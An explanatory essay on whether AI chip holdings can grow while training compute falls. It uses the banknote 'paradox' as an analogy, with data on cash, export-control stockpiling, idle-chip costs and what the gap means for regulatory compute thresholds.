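# Can AI chip stocks rise while training compute falls, and what would that mean for compute thresholds?

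## What are the stock and the flow of AI compute?

Governments and researchers judge who is building advanced AI partly by the number of chips someone holds and partly by the number of calculations used to train a model. Can the number of chips rise while the number of calculations falls, as the number of banknotes has grown while cash payments declined? If so, which rules would fail?

The first number is a stock, measured on a given date, like the water in a reservoir. The second is a flow added up over a period, like the water that left through one pipe last year. People in the field call both "compute", so it helps to distinguish them before comparing them.

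### Chips and operations

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many of them at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power to run them.

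A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The number of FLOP measures the work a chip has done, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its capacity, or how fast it can work. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, a chip with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If the chip runs at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Its capacity stays the same all week, while the total work grows only as long as the chip runs.

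A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. For the H100, the Nvidia chip that the field uses as its standard reference, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, these figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips numbers set to zero, and they halve without it. The ordinary, "dense" peaks are therefore 1,979 trillion at 8 bits and about 989 trillion at 16. Because 1,979 trillion is both the sparse 16-bit peak and the dense 8-bit peak, it is easy to be wrong by a factor of two.

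Real fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the compute available to large developers, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit is based on 8-bit arithmetic, calculations for 16-bit training have to use about half the 8-bit peak. For example, a million H100s have a peak of about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits and 1 × 10^21 at 16 bits.

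H100e is also a narrow measure because it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter especially for running finished models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data and short analyses, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### What the chips do

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of data by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up. Post-training adjusts the parameters further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is updated based on its scores. Alongside both stages, developers run experiments in which they test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data, and train some models that they never release. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions.

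The balance between these kinds of work changes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that supervised fine-tuning, one form of post-training, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, it estimates that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget.

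The line between training and inference is also blurry. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that mastered Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so nearly all of its training consisted of running the model. Reinforcement learning for language models has a similar structure. Running a model to train it counts as training here, because it serves to produce the model.

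### The accounting identity

Erben and colleagues calculate the compute used in a single training run by multiplying the number of GPUs, the peak FLOP/s of each, the duration of the run, and the share of that peak the chips achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database of models, gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Training it took roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip, and assuming the chips achieved 30% of that, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

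A whole fleet needs two further terms, because some of the chips that a company holds are not running and some of those that run are not training anything:

training compute = K × a × s × u × T

K is the peak FLOP/s of the chip stock, a is the share of that stock which is operational, s is the share of operational chip time that goes to training, u is utilization, and T is the length of the period in seconds. This equation is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition and does not explain why any of its terms would change.

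The chip stock, K, includes every chip held at a given date, installed or not. Multiplying K by a gives the operational stock, the chips that have power and can run. The two differ partly because delivery and installation take time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which divides the world's chips among the companies that own them, relies mainly on the revenue that chip sellers record on delivery. That delivery may be to a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months after the hardware reaches its final owner.

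A company's s depends on whether its fleet means the chips it owns or the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Google rents out many of the chips it owns. The identity holds for either fleet, as long as every term describes the same one.

Utilization, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful model calculations while a job runs. It stays well below 1, since chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the usual range for training language models, and Epoch AI's guide puts large training runs at around 30 to 50%. Reinforcement learning does worse. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training and a lower range for reinforcement learning. So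 u can drop when a developer moves chip time from one stage of training to another, with no chip leaving training at all. (Time that a chip spends idle between jobs belongs in s. Subtracting it from u as well would count it twice.)

Over two periods of equal length, training compute falls whenever a × s × u shrinks by a larger factor than K grows. Take an invented company that owns nothing but H100s and trains at 16 bits, and let "training" cover all its work on developing models:

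| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 100,000 H100s | 300,000 H100s |
| Operational share (a) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of chip time in training (s) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utilization (u) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Training compute in the year | about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP | about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

In year one the stock has a peak of 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The three shares multiply to 0.18, which leaves 1.78 × 10^19 FLOP/s of useful training, or about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP over the year. In year two the peak triples, but the shares multiply to only 0.048, so training compute falls by a fifth.

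Neither change alone would have reduced training compute. If the company had failed to install its new chips but kept half its chip time in training, training compute would have doubled. It would have grown by a fifth if the company had moved chip time to inference but installed new chips as promptly as before.

Fast growth in the chip stock also limits how long such a period can last. If the stock triples every year, training compute keeps falling only if a × s × u shrinks by more than two-thirds each year. Starting from 0.18, the product would have to be below 0.06 after one year and below 0.02 after two, by which time the company would hardly be training models. If the stock grows by 10% a year, the product has to shrink by only just over 9% a year. A long divergence is therefore more likely where growth in chips has slowed.

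The invented company's capacity to train rose while the amount of training it did fell. One measure of this capacity is the time to threshold, which is how long a fleet would take to reach a given training total, here 10^26 FLOP, one of the levels that legislators have chosen. It equals that total divided by the speed at which the fleet can train. If the company used every operational chip for training at 40% utilization, the first year's fleet would need about a month and the second year's would need 16 days.

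An outsider might also miss the example's fall of a fifth, unless somebody measured both years in the same way. Researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model, counting roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model trains on. Across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues compared, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is a larger difference than a fall of a fifth.

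### Three meanings of "training compute"

The example counted all the compute the company used to develop models, which is called its R&D compute. Published figures for well-known models usually cover a much smaller amount, the compute used in the final training run, which is the pre-training and post-training that produced one released model. The total for all final runs in a year falls between the two.

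Denain and Wu compared the compute used for final training runs with total R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The sample is only three companies, and the estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, one of which Denain and Wu estimated had cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of FLOP than of spending. Even so, most of the R&D compute at all three companies seems to have gone to work other than the final runs that produced released models.

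Suppose, then, that the invented company puts 10% of its R&D compute into final runs in year one, all of it for a single model. In year two it has learned which ideas work, puts 20% into final runs, and divides that equally among three models:

| Measure | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 100,000 H100s | 300,000 H100s | triples |
| R&D compute | 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP | down by a fifth |
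| All final runs | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP | up by 60% |
| Largest final run | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | down by almost half |

This company's training compute fell if we measure its R&D or its largest model, but not if we add up its final runs. A developer that spends a year on experiments and releases nothing has no final runs that year, even if its chips were always busy. A stock-flow divergence therefore has to mean a period in which the chip stock rises while a *stated* measure of training compute falls. Otherwise, two people can look at the same company and disagree about whether one has happened.

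### What a compute threshold is for

A compute threshold is a level of compute at which a legal duty begins. A training threshold applies to the FLOP used to train one model; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter for finding the few models that deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so a regulator does not have to test every model. The cost of large runs also keeps most small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler do not think the threshold should determine which safeguards a model needs, because compute is only a crude proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded experiments from the count because, they argue, these advance the field in general more than any particular model. Under that rule,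 a company's R&D compute could double without bringing any of its models closer to the threshold.

A capacity threshold is based on how many chips a cluster, company or country has, or on their peak FLOP/s. It applies whether the chips are used for training, used for inference or left idle.

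## Why do banknotes pile up while cash payments fall?

The stock of banknotes has kept growing while people have paid with them less and less. In his speech *Banknotes in circulation*, Bailey (2009), then chief cashier of the Bank of England, called this "the paradox of banknotes". The value of the Bank's notes had risen from about £15 billion in the mid-1990s to £45 billion, while cash had fallen from over 80% of retail transactions in the mid-1980s to 60%. *The paradox of banknotes* (Zamora-Pérez, 2021), written for the European Central Bank (ECB), described the same pattern in the euro area.

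### The figures since then

Britain is the clearest case because it has totals for both banknotes and cash payments. The value of Bank of England notes in circulation rose from £56.2 billion in February 2014 to £91.5 billion in February 2026, according to the Bank's *Banknote statistics*. Over a shorter period, the trade body UK Finance counted a fall in cash payments from 6 billion in 2023 (Credit Connect's *Over half of people now use mobile wallets*) to 3.9 billion in 2025 (STV News' *Cash expected to make up just 4% of payments by 2035*). Cash fell from 45% of all payments in 2015 to 8% in 2025. There are now nearly 5 billion Bank of England notes, more than the number of cash payments made in 2025.

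Euro notes in circulation were worth €1,293 billion at the end of 2019. The ECB (2026) put their value at €1,619 billion in December 2025, but growth has slowed. *Making cash fit for the future* (Esselink, 2026) reports growth of 2.6% over the year to April 2026, or 2.1% without Bulgaria, which had just adopted the euro. If prices rise at the ECB's 2% target, the value of notes in circulation is barely growing in real terms.

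The main evidence on euro cash payments is a series of surveys. According to the ECB's *Study on the payment attitudes of consumers in the euro area 2024* (2024), people used cash for 72% of payments in shops and other physical places in 2019, and for 52% in 2024. Over the same years, the share of day-to-day payments made in physical places fell from 87% to 75% as shopping moved online. Cash payments in physical places therefore fell from about 63% of all day-to-day payments to 39%. For their number to have held steady, the total number of day-to-day payments would have had to grow by about 60%, which seems unlikely.

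The number of euro cash payments has almost certainly fallen, but their total value may not have. Cash made up 47% of spending in physical places in 2019 and 39% in 2024. If total spending there grew by 21% over those years, people spent as many euros in cash in 2024 as in 2019. High inflation alone could have caused that much growth.

### Velocity

In economics, velocity is the payments made over a period divided by the money held. In 2019 euro area consumers paid €1,993 billion in cash. Dividing that by the €1,293 billion of notes gives a velocity of about 1.5 a year. For chips, the counterpart of velocity is the product of operational share, training share and utilization. Payments can fall while notes increase only if velocity falls by a larger factor than notes grow.

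Average velocity can mislead because it combines notes that people use differently. Zamora-Pérez estimates that people held only €260–280 billion of the euro notes for payments within the euro area. If so, those notes changed hands seven or eight times a year and the rest hardly at all. When the hoard grows, the average can fall even if people spend the cash in their wallets as quickly as before.

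de Pastor, Frangin and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of recent shocks on banknote circulation in France*, estimated velocity in two ways. One compares the notes that return to cash centres with the notes in circulation, which gives the average number of months a note stays out. The other divides consumers' cash spending by the value of notes issued. Both show a long decline. The €100 note is an exception, since it began to come back sooner after 2021. de Pastor and colleagues suspect that people abroad were sending these notes back in bulk, in which case the faster return had nothing to do with spending.

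### What currency over GDP can show

Where nobody has counted cash payments, analysts often divide the currency in circulation by GDP. The link between this ratio and payments is simple:

cash payments / GDP = velocity × (currency / GDP)

The ratio therefore tracks the weight of cash payments in the economy only if velocity has stayed constant, which is in doubt. GDP is also a poor stand-in for cash spending, because it includes investment and public services, which hardly anyone buys with notes.

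Bank of England notes fell from 6% of GDP in 1970 to 2.4% in the mid-1990s, then recovered to 3.2% by 2009. Bailey attributed the fall to high inflation, which made notes expensive to hold, and to employers no longer paying wages in cash. Yet in the mid-1980s, well into that decline, shoppers still used cash for more than four in five retail transactions. When the ratio later rose, cash's share of retail transactions was falling.

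A rising ratio of currency to GDP shows that currency has grown faster than the economy, so economic growth alone cannot explain the increase. It does not by itself prove that cash payments fell. CashEssentials' *The enduring importance of cash* reports that the ratio plateaued across many countries between 2016 and 2024, averaging around 9% in advanced economies by 2024. *Tap a card, pay by phone, but cash still holds its own* (2026), a brief from the Bank for International Settlements, likewise finds that cash in circulation has largely stabilised while withdrawals decline. The description of banknotes "piling up" therefore fits the two decades before 2021 better than the present.

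### How the ECB splits the notes

To find out who holds the notes and why, Zamora-Pérez divided the euro notes of 2019 into three parts:

| Purpose | Share of value | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payments within the euro area | 20–22% | €260–280 billion |
| Store of value within the euro area | 28–50% | about €360–650 billion |
| Held outside the euro area, for any purpose | 30–50% | about €390–650 billion |

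Nobody can observe these shares directly, but the seasonal method is one way to estimate the first. People need more cash for shopping in some months, above all before Christmas, while hoards stay roughly the same all year. The analyst compares the seasonal swing in all notes with the swing in a kind of cash that people use only for payments. For example, if this benchmark rises by 10% in December, the total rises by 2%, and hoards do not change, then a fifth of the notes must be in use for payments.

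The result depends heavily on the benchmark used to represent pure payment cash, and Zamora-Pérez used two. The seasonal swing in €10 notes is too weak because some of them sit in drawers, so dividing by it gives too high a share, 30%. The swing in bank vault cash is too strong because banks add safety stocks before busy periods, so dividing by it gives too low a share, 13%. The central estimate of 21.5% is the midpoint. The assumption about hoards is also doubtful for notes abroad, where part of the demand comes from tourism, which has its own seasons.

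Another method estimates the share of notes used for payments from return frequency, which is the number of notes that come back to central banks in a year divided by the average number in circulation. If notes used only for payments came back five times a year, hoarded notes never came back, and the average note came back once, a fifth of the notes would be used for payments. With the real data, this method gives a share of 15% to 25% under two extreme assumptions.

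The return rate can understate how much a note is used for payments, because a note can change hands many times without returning to a central bank. In Bailey's figures, a £10 note passed through a cash centre for sorting nine times a year, a £20 note four and a half times and a £50 note just under once, as one would expect if people spend small notes and save large ones. But the £5 note, Britain's most transactional, came through only one and a half times, so its return rate alone would suggest that people were saving it. Few cash machines dispensed £5 notes, so those already in circulation passed from hand to hand for longer before anyone banked them.

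The introduction of a second series of euro notes offered a way to check this. Central banks replaced old notes as they came back, so the new series gradually took over. Zamora-Pérez projected that the new series would level off at around 86–89% of small-denomination notes but only 70% of €50 notes. The old notes that don't come back may be lost, hoarded or abroad, and they make up a much larger share of the €50s.

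The share abroad is even less certain. Recorded shipments through banks account for only 13% of the notes, but tourists and migrants also carry cash across borders. One ECB method gives about 30%. Two others give about 50%. One of these compares the euro's seasonal pattern with the Canadian dollar's, and the other compares the age of euro notes with that of Danish notes. The domestic store of value is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so the uncertainty in those parts makes its range wide.

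### Rival explanations

Low interest rates are the simplest explanation. Notes pay no interest, so holding them means giving up the interest the money could earn elsewhere, which is almost nothing when rates are near zero. Banks clearly respond to this. Between 2014, when the ECB's deposit rate went below zero, and the end of 2019, the cash in their vaults grew by €30 billion, or 60%. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025) found that banks sent notes back in large amounts when the ECB raised rates in July 2022. However, vault cash was only about 7% of all euro notes in 2019, and the public barely followed the banks. Its demand for new notes dipped in 2022 but never turned negative, and then recovered.

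Fear explains the sudden jumps. In 2020 euro notes in circulation increased by more than €140 billion, compared with an average of about €55 billion a year before the pandemic. This was mainly because fewer notes came back to central banks, which did not issue unusually many over the year as a whole. Withdrawals were below normal for much of the year, but deposits fell further. Faella and Zamora-Pérez estimate that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine raised daily net issuance by 36% for a month in five euro area countries near the fighting. Bailey observed a similar rise during the financial crisis, when the value of £50 notes in circulation rose from £7 billion to £9 billion in about two years.

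Foreign demand matters more for the long trend. The share of euro notes held abroad rose by 10 to 15 percentage points between 2008 and 2018, by either of the two methods that cover those years. But foreign demand cannot explain the jump in 2020, when more notes entered the euro area through banks than left it.

The shadow economy is the hardest explanation to test. Finextra's *Bank of England stocks the cash vault as demand continues to grow* reports that the Bank judged in 2015 that people in the UK held at most half of its notes for legitimate purposes, with the rest overseas or in the shadow economy. In a German survey that Zamora-Pérez cites, people with laxer attitudes to tax were no more likely to keep cash aside, though tax evaders may not answer such questions honestly. If the shadow economy does hold a large share of the notes, some notes that appear to be hoarded are changing hands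 in payments that no survey records, and the true velocity of cash is higher than measured.

These explanations are compatible, and each fits some episodes better than others. None of them involves buying things in ordinary shops.

### Sweden, where the stock fell too

In Sweden, by contrast, cash holdings fell along with cash payments. The public's holdings of notes and coins fell from a peak of SEK 100.8 billion in December 2006 to SEK 53.4 billion in January 2018, according to TradingView's *Sweden Money Supply M0*. In surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop fell from 40% to 5% over fifteen years, according to its *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

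Swedes kept reducing their holdings of banknotes even after the Riksbank cut its policy rate below zero in February 2015, so a low cost of holding cash is not enough to make the stock of banknotes grow. People also need a reason to hold them. CMSPI's *State of the Industry Report* (2025) quotes the Riksbank's tentative explanation that measures making cash less attractive coincided with the arrival of Swish, a mobile payment service.

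Since 2018 even Sweden has seen a mild version of the paradox. The Riksbank's *Annual Report 2025* puts notes and coins at SEK 56.0 billion at the end of that year. This measure includes cash held by banks, so it is not quite comparable. Still, the stock has evidently stopped falling sharply, while the share of shoppers paying cash halved between 2023 and 2025. The Riksbank now advises households to keep about SEK 1,000 per adult at home in case digital payments fail, which gives Swedes a reason to hold cash they do not intend to spend.

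### Three conditions

For banknotes to pile up while cash payments fell, people needed a reason to hold notes other than to pay with them. Savers, frightened households and people in countries with weak currencies all had one, and most Swedes apparently did not. Holding notes also had to cost little. The value of British notes fell relative to GDP when inflation was high, and euro area banks returned cash as soon as interest rates rose.

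The third condition is that nobody can directly observe how people use notes. This did not make the stock grow, but it meant that central banks could only estimate why the stock had become a much less reliable guide to payments. *A tale of transactions* reports that euro area consumers carry €59 on average, whereas Zamora-Pérez's estimates imply reserves of €1,270 to €2,310 per adult within the euro area, including those of companies and banks. Surveys have not located most of that money. AI chips would have to meet the first two conditions for their stock to diverge from training compute in the same way. How far they meet the third depends on what outsiders can learn from signs such as power use.

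## Why would anyone hold AI chips without training on them?

Companies hold AI chips for several reasons besides training models. Leaving a chip idle is expensive, so in most of these cases the owner uses it for something else or lets another company use it.

### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese technology companies have stockpiled AI chips in case they cannot buy them later. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules since. In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had a "pretty good inventory", as Toh reported in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*. Tencent had been the first to order the H800, a less powerful version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Lau expected the inventory to last for at least "a couple of generations" of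 Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model. Eighteen months later, the company said it could still train "for a few more generations", according to KrASIA's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*.

Unlike cash, a chip held in reserve can be used all year and still be available at the end, though a little older. A company can therefore hold more chips as a precaution without using a smaller share of them. Lau's statements do not show that Tencent had chips in storage, and he also said that Tencent would try to keep most of its high-performance chips for training.

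The rush of early 2025 was for the H20, a still weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reported that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One source put these orders at more than $12 billion. The Information reported at least $16 billion in orders from Chinese companies as a group in the first three months of the year.

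Deliveries were much smaller than orders. In April the US government began to require a licence for H20 exports. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. The sales were less than a third of the orders that The Information reported, although the two periods do not match exactly. If a million H20s cost at least $12 billion, $4.6 billion bought at most about 380,000.

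Those chips added little training capacity. KrASIA puts the H20 at roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training, so 380,000 of them would train about as fast as 38,000 H100s. The H20s are better suited to inference, which Tencent needed more of because it had begun adding the Chinese model DeepSeek to WeChat in February.

One report does describe a company with more chips than it needed. The Chinese business outlet Caijing claimed that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips and sold some to its rivals, including about 2 billion yuan's worth to Tencent, according to Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. ByteDance called this untrue. The claimed stockpile would equal about four-fifths of Nvidia's sales in China in the year to January 2025, though ByteDance could have built it up over several years. Even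 if Caijing was right, the chips ByteDance sold went to companies that wanted them for AI work.

### Chips without power or buildings

Other companies hold idle chips because they have nowhere to run them. On a podcast in 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was not the supply of chips but that "I don't have warm shells to plug into", meaning data centre buildings with power. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* took its title from the same remark. Nadella said this "may" happen, then added that it was "my problem today". His remark is good evidence that Microsoft lacked powered buildings, but he didn't say how many chips it had left over.

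Even without a power shortage, some chips will have been delivered but not yet used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said a matter of weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

The share of delivered chips that are not yet running depends on how fast the stock is growing. Suppose that installation always takes three months. If the stock triples every year, the share is about 24%. If it grows by 10% a year, the share is just over 2%. As long as the delay and the growth rate stay the same, the share is constant and the operational stock grows as fast as the chip stock. The operational stock would stop growing only if the delay lengthened by a month every month.

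A worsening power shortage could start a period in which chip stocks rise while training compute falls. Ordinary installation delays could not sustain one, because a long period of this kind is more likely when chip stocks grow slowly, and slow growth also shrinks the backlog of chips waiting to be installed.

### Chips to rent out or borrow against

Investors buy chips because they expect them to be worth something later, but a chip's value to an investor depends on somebody using it.

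In December 2026, CoreWeave set terms for a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for a contract with Meta, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). The collateral is Meta's agreement to rent the chips. The loan yields 7.6% or slightly more, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 16%, according to *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Lenders seem willing to accept less than half the return when a large customer has promised to rent the chips.

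Some lenders also bet on customers who have not signed yet. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, 2026). CoreWeave will probably have to rent the chips out again to cover the last two years of the loan. If xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, defaults, its lenders have the right to take over its Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they have their money back. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, doubts that this right is worth as much as it appears, because a cluster loses its value without the people who know how to run it.

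Some renters hoarded AI chips in early 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that customers without long contracts refused to give up their chips even as prices rose. But some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them, so at least part of this spare capacity went back into use.

### Inference and recommendations

Companies use many AI chips for work other than training. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs its Gemini models for companies. By outside estimates, Meta was using roughly half of its compute in mid-2025 for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI cites both figures and thinks Meta has probably moved more of its chips to frontier AI since then.

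AI chips that aren't used for training are still used for other work, much as banknotes in the shadow economy are still spent. Somebody who looked only at training would wrongly conclude that the chips were idle.

Newer chips may also be more likely to be used for inference. SemiAnalysis found that inference for some large models runs best on Nvidia's latest systems, while H100s can still offer the best value for training. If companies divide their chips this way, much of the growth in the chip stock will go to inference, and training compute will grow more slowly. But companies can reverse this, since the newer chips can also train models.

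### What an idle year costs

*NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the chip rental company Spheron, found H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 each in July 2026, not including a server. We assume a price of $30,000.

One measure of the cost of leaving a chip idle for a year is the rent the owner gives up. SemiAnalysis put the rent on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, or about $20,600 a year. Switching the chip off saves little. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to run, or about 2.4% of the initial outlay, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, even if the server, network and building double the outlay to $60,000 per chip, the owner saves only about $1,400 a year.

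The other way is to count the cost of owning the chip. At 7.6% interest, tying up $30,000 for a year costs $2,280. The chip also loses value. Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, but sceptics think three would be more realistic. A $30,000 chip loses $5,000 a year over six years, or $10,000 a year over three.

| Asset | Way of counting | Calculation | Cost of one idle year |
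|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Lost rent, less running costs | $20,600 − $1,400 | about $19,200 |
| H100 | Interest and depreciation over three years | $2,280 + $10,000 | about $12,300 |
| H100 | Interest and depreciation over six years | $2,280 + $5,000 | about $7,300 |
| $30,000 in banknotes | Interest at the same rate | $2,280 | about $2,300 |

Lost rent is another way of counting the same loss as interest and depreciation, so adding them together would count it twice. An owner who rents the chip out still pays interest, and the chip still loses value, but the rent covers those costs. Lost rent is the right measure for a company like Microsoft, which already had chips and could have sold their use. Interest and depreciation are the right measure for a company deciding whether to buy chips and store them, since without the purchase it would have had neither the costs nor the rent.

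Lost rent is higher partly because rent also covers the server, network and building, and partly because owners can charge more than their costs during a shortage. The gap can also widen quickly. The trading platform Ornn put the H100's rent at $3.28 an hour in September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At that rate, a year's rent would be about $28,700, close to the price of the card.

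The interest in the table is probably too low for a chip that really is idle, since CoreWeave's 7.6% rate depends on Meta's promise to rent the chips. At the 16% CoreWeave pays on its unsecured bonds, interest alone would cost $4,800 a year per chip. Most savers give up much less than 7.6% by holding cash.

On these figures, storing a chip for a year costs between a quarter and two-fifths of its price. A company might pay that as insurance against an export ban, especially if it thinks a ban is close. An executive quoted by KrASIA said Chinese companies expected the H20 restrictions. But few companies could justify paying that much every year for chips they never use.

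### How fast do chips lose value?

The cost of holding a chip depends heavily on its useful life, which is in dispute. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle used to spread the cost of their servers over three or four years, but now use five or six. This lowers the expense they report each year and raises their reported profits. Michael Burry, the investor whom *The Big Short* made famous, estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

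Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, counters that companies can have good reasons to keep the same equipment for different lengths of time, and that a company that assumes too long a life has to report the loss eventually. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster. It also took charges of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. Around the same time, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

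The hardware seems to last well beyond three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google retired the last of its P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, but not because the chips had stopped working. McNulty gives a failure rate of about 9% a year, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. But Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, and that a restart fixes most of the memory errors behind them. In a university cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, operators replaced cards at annual rates of 0.36% and 0.82%. They replaced only six cards in all, so these rates are imprecise, but they are far below 9%.

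A working chip can still lose most of its value if newer chips do the same work more cheaply, and for two years this seemed to be happening as rents fell. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, one-year contracts for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Most people in the market expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

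Instead, GPU-hour prices rose, reaching $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026, and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Epoch AI put the increase at roughly 30% by May and suggested that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the likely cause. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that the spot rent for Nvidia's newer B200 rose 28% between May and November, more than for the H100 or A100.

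Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found, however, that the median advertised rent for the oldest group of chips fell 40%, from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. The size of the drop is uncertain because the providers and chip models on offer changed, but it suggests that a shortage delays a chip's loss of value but doesn't prevent it.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the accounting dispute is not settled by the fact that old chips still work. High rents don't settle it either, because rents during a shortage reveal little about rents afterwards. The 2026 shortage does, however, affect the cost of holding chips. If an H100 kept its resale price for a year, owning it cost only the interest on the money tied up in it. But the resale price held up because other people would pay to use the chip, so an owner who left it idle also gave up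 a high rent.

### Banknotes or spare capacity?

Holding AI chips is most like holding banknotes when the motive is precaution. People stockpile both because they fear losing access, and they do so in bursts around a crisis or a new rule. The comparison also works for hidden use, because an outsider cannot tell what a company's chips are being used for just from knowing how many it has.

The comparison with banknotes works badly for chips that sit idle for years. A banknote keeps its face value and earns nothing whether or not it circulates, but a chip's owner loses rent every hour the chip is off and will find it outdated long before ten years have passed. The owner also needs power and a building to get any use from it.

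Such chips more closely resemble spare industrial capacity. China has built more wind and solar power in regions such as Inner Mongolia than the electricity system can absorb, so the plants have to generate less than they could. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that the government now wants data centres to use the surplus. The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing power as electricity demand to connect directly to clean energy.

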